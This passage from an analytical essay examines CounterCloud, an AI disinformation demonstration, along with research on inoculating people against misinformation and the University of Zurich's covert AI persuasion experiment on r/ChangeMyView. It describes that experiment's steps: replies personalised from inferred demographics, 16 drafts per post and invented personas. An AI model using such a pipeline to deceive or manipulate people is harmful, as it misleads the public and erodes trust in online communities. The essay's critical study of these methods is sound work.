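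Volume could also help operations that don't need a mass audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works poorly for these. It cites a commercial service, discovered by Anthropic in 2025, that used fake social media personas to promote political narratives for clients. Anthropic called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities instead of trying to go viral. Maintaining many such relationships takes a lot of writing, which AI can produce at low cost.

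CounterCloud had no amplifiers and no established accounts. Its best chance of an audience was probably its counter-tweets, because a reply to a popular account can appear in front of that account's followers. But the Iranian operators in 2026 and a Rwandan network that OpenAI banned in 2024 both posted comments in bulk and got little response. If Nea Paw had made the site public and sent the tweets, CounterCloud would most likely have reached Category 2 at best.

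## Whether building and showing it was a sound warning

Near the end of the video, Nea Paw argues for putting the CounterCloud website on the open internet after all. Visitors would see how the system works as well as the articles, and could enter their own narratives and news feeds. A clear notice would mark the site as disinformation in progress. Nea Paw thinks this would do more good than harm, because it would make the technology less mysterious and help "inoculate the population" against machine-written content.

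The argument rests on two other claims. One is that people will build such systems regardless, since private models without safety measures will always be available, if only underground. The other is that people resist manipulation better once they have seen how it works. On the project's website, Nea Paw compared this to advertising. Someone in the 1940s might have expected a device that shows ads all day to end independent thought, yet people today barely notice the ads on their phones. People may barely notice them, but advertisers still pay for these ads, which suggests that the ads still influence people.

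Nea Paw rejected an unlabelled release because it would have meant actively spreading propaganda, and because nobody could know where the material would end up. A label addresses only the first concern, since visitors could copy an article and post it elsewhere without the notice. A site where anyone can enter a narrative and collect finished articles is also a free propaganda service, even with a label. Nea Paw does not explain how the public version would have prevented such misuse.

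### Propagandists and open access

Nea Paw was right that others would build such systems. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) finds that influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, before work on CounterCloud began. CopyCop grew from 12 websites in 2024 to more than 300 by September 2025, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* puts the network's output at thousands of stories a day.

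A network like that had little to learn from a video about news feeds and prompts. The worry that propagandists will learn from a demonstration applies more to small operators. In an online discussion of the video, one commenter feared that most people would ignore the warning while scammers noticed the opportunity. But Nea Paw released no code or prompts, so someone who only watched the video would still have had to do most of the work of building a similar system.

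More detailed instructions can make AI disinformation more believable. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and had a language model use the catalogue to write false claims. Simulated readers rated these 2.94 out of 7 for believability, compared with 2.68 for claims the model wrote without the catalogue. The gain was small, but the researchers share their prompts and the false claims only on request, case by case.

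Boucher wanted to go further than Nea Paw and make tools like CounterCloud open-source, so that people could examine how they work and find ways to counter them. Boucher argued that some kind of balance was more likely if many groups with different views had these tools than if only a few powerful actors did. Boucher trusted competition more than regulation or watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), and pointed out that AI also helps the people who detect disinformation campaigns. Nea Paw similarly saw a bigger risk in one country having a perfect disinformation machine while others had none.

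The argument about examining the tools is stronger than the one about competition. Competition would even out the supply of text, but an operator with established accounts and friendly media outlets would still reach far more people than one without them. Opposing falsehoods also don't cancel out, because a reader who meets invented stories from both sides may just stop believing the news.

### More discerning or more distrustful

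A warning about disinformation can make people better at telling real news from fake, or it can make them doubt both. Suppose someone reads ten genuine news stories and ten fake ones, and believes seven of the genuine stories and five of the fakes. After a warning, the same person believes five genuine stories and three fakes. Belief in each kind has fallen by two stories, so the reader has become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. A useful warning would reduce belief in the fakes without reducing belief in the genuine stories.

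*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with films somewhat like Nea Paw's video. Some of the 897 Canadian adults who took part watched short films about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce either political disinformation or art. Like the CounterCloud video, the films showed what the technology could do without teaching viewers how to spot its products. They made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling genuine news from fake.

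Some of that distrust may have good effects. *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports that this slightly reduced their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months slightly more of them had kept their subscriptions. People who worry about fakes may value a familiar source more. These people already read a major newspaper, though, and someone without a trusted outlet has no obvious source to rely on.

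Nea Paw's proposed public site would have been more like *Bad News*, an online game in which players run a fake-news operation and learn manipulation techniques by using them. Researchers have argued for years about whether the game works. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis in which it made players more reluctant to believe headlines but, in all but two cases, no better at telling true ones from false. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos did improve discernment. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the researchers found no sign that the games and videos bred general distrust.

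The larger analysis deserves more weight, although one of its authors, Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote an early study of the game. Most such experiments ask people to judge headlines, which puts them on their guard. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people apply the training unprompted while scrolling, and found that it had limited effect.

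Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested written warnings. Guo and colleagues taught some of their 749 American participants to recognise persuasion strategies common in misinformation, had them practise on three examples, and reminded them that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. The training widened the gap between the two ratings by 0.23 points on average, which was not statistically significant. On topics that participants called unfamiliar, it widened the gap by a statistically significant 0.42 points. Belief in true claims stayed the same.

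The reminder may matter, because when Guo and colleagues gave the strategies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, the model treated true claims as less credible than before, with no change for false ones. They did not detect this effect in people.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a much larger effect with much less teaching. Their 3,208 participants talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A short notice beforehand cut the change in their views by about half, without showing them how the chatbot worked. It said that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

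But these participants read the warning just before the conversation and knew they were talking to an AI. CounterCloud's articles were attributed to invented journalists, so its readers would have had no such cue. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether the warning made people more discerning or just harder to persuade, even with good arguments.

Nea Paw's inoculation claim is therefore half right. Practice with manipulation techniques can help people judge unfamiliar claims, and a timely warning can make an argument less persuasive. But a video that mainly impresses viewers with how good the fakes are seems more likely to leave them doubting everything. The experiments also cover only part of CounterCloud's deception, since a reader could correctly judge every factual claim in one of its more careful rebuttals and still believe that a real reporter wrote it.

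### Testing on people who have not agreed

Another commenter in the online discussion thought Nea Paw had missed an opportunity. The project set out to show that automated disinformation was more than a theory, but nobody saw the output, so it did not prove that anyone would be fooled. Believing an article and learning the truth months later would have taught someone more than any video could. The commenter added that if such systems were so easy to build, others were probably running them already and one more would do little harm.

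Others replied that people resent being tricked and that false stories can circulate for years. Many who saw the articles would never see the correction, or would not care because the story suited them. One suggested exposing an existing disinformation campaign.

A little over a year later, researchers at the University of Zurich began roughly the kind of test the commenter wanted. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes a system with some resemblance to CounterCloud:

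1. A language model filtered out posts that required recent knowledge.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.
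3. The system wrote 16 drafts, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it without saying that AI had written it.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers say no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the accounts' replies.

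These impressive figures come from people who had asked to hear the other side. The researchers also dropped more than half of the posts because users had deleted them, which left 478. The human figure includes hasty comments, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. Even so, the generic and personalised replies also outdid most of the forum's expert debaters. False identities may explain some of the persuasion. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

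The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the use of AI. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust the forum if they could not tell whether they were arguing with bots.

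The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. It later told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*) that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and made non-binding recommendations for changes. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data.

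The episode supports Nea Paw's decision to keep the site private. The Zurich team had a university's backing and a person checking every comment, but it still damaged a community's trust and decided not to publish its results. CounterCloud invented historical events and published everything without human review, so an undisclosed release could easily have done more harm.

Simulation avoids deceiving anyone, which is one reason Olejnik's IO Factory used simulated users. Guo and colleagues likewise tested their 2,000 deliberately persuasive false claims only on simulated readers, because they considered it inappropriate to show people so many. But their other results show that simulated readers can be misleading. The same training widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points in people and by 1.29 points, more than five times as much, in a language model playing American adults.

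Nea Paw could also have asked volunteers to read the password-protected articles alongside real news, and told them afterwards which was which. That would have tested the claim that 90% of the articles were convincing, though not whether they could find an audience. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

### The proposed remedies

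Nea Paw discussed several defences, doubted most of them, and concluded that society would probably have to try them all together.

Browsers could detect AI-generated text and alert the reader. Nea Paw expected this to create another antivirus industry, with detection and disguise forever catching up with each other. PGI still wanted tools to detect, flag and ideally delete harmful AI content. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) calls the race to tell machine-written from human-written content "a lost cause" in practice. It also argues that the race confuses how someone made a text with whether they meant to deceive, and plenty of honest writing now involves AI.

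Warnings from social media platforms have a similar weakness. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had no significant effect on support for the policy the content described. Labels can also make unlabelled material look more trustworthy, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes from earlier research on misinformation warnings. Propagandists who avoid the label could therefore seem more credible because other content is labelled.

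Nea Paw thought that blaming companies like OpenAI for disinformation was like blaming Google for phishing because it made Gmail. Model providers' controls catch some propagandists, including the Russian and Iranian operators OpenAI exposed in October 2026, but they cannot stop someone with a private model. CounterCloud's rebuild showed this, and CopyCop has since confirmed it on a much larger scale.

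Nea Paw and PGI disagreed about regulation. PGI wanted clear rules for AI developers and users. Nea Paw compared such rules to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s and feared they would drive research underground. Boucher expected regulations to vary between countries and to have little effect on people with malicious intent. In 2026 Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia judged that existing regulation and safeguards were still not enough to prevent misuse at scale. The encryption comparison is strongest as an argument against laws that restrict the models themselves. It is weaker against a rule banning networks of fake accounts, which would apply whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

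PGI considered public education the most important remedy and said that how convincing these campaigns are depends wholly on how educated people are. That is too strong, since the people Orchinik and Rand warned still moved about half as far as people who weren't warned. PGI also wanted to teach people to detect when someone is using AI, but readers largely couldn't do this even in tests with 2024 models. Someone suspicious of a CounterCloud article would have done better to look up the journalist than to try to tell whether AI wrote it.
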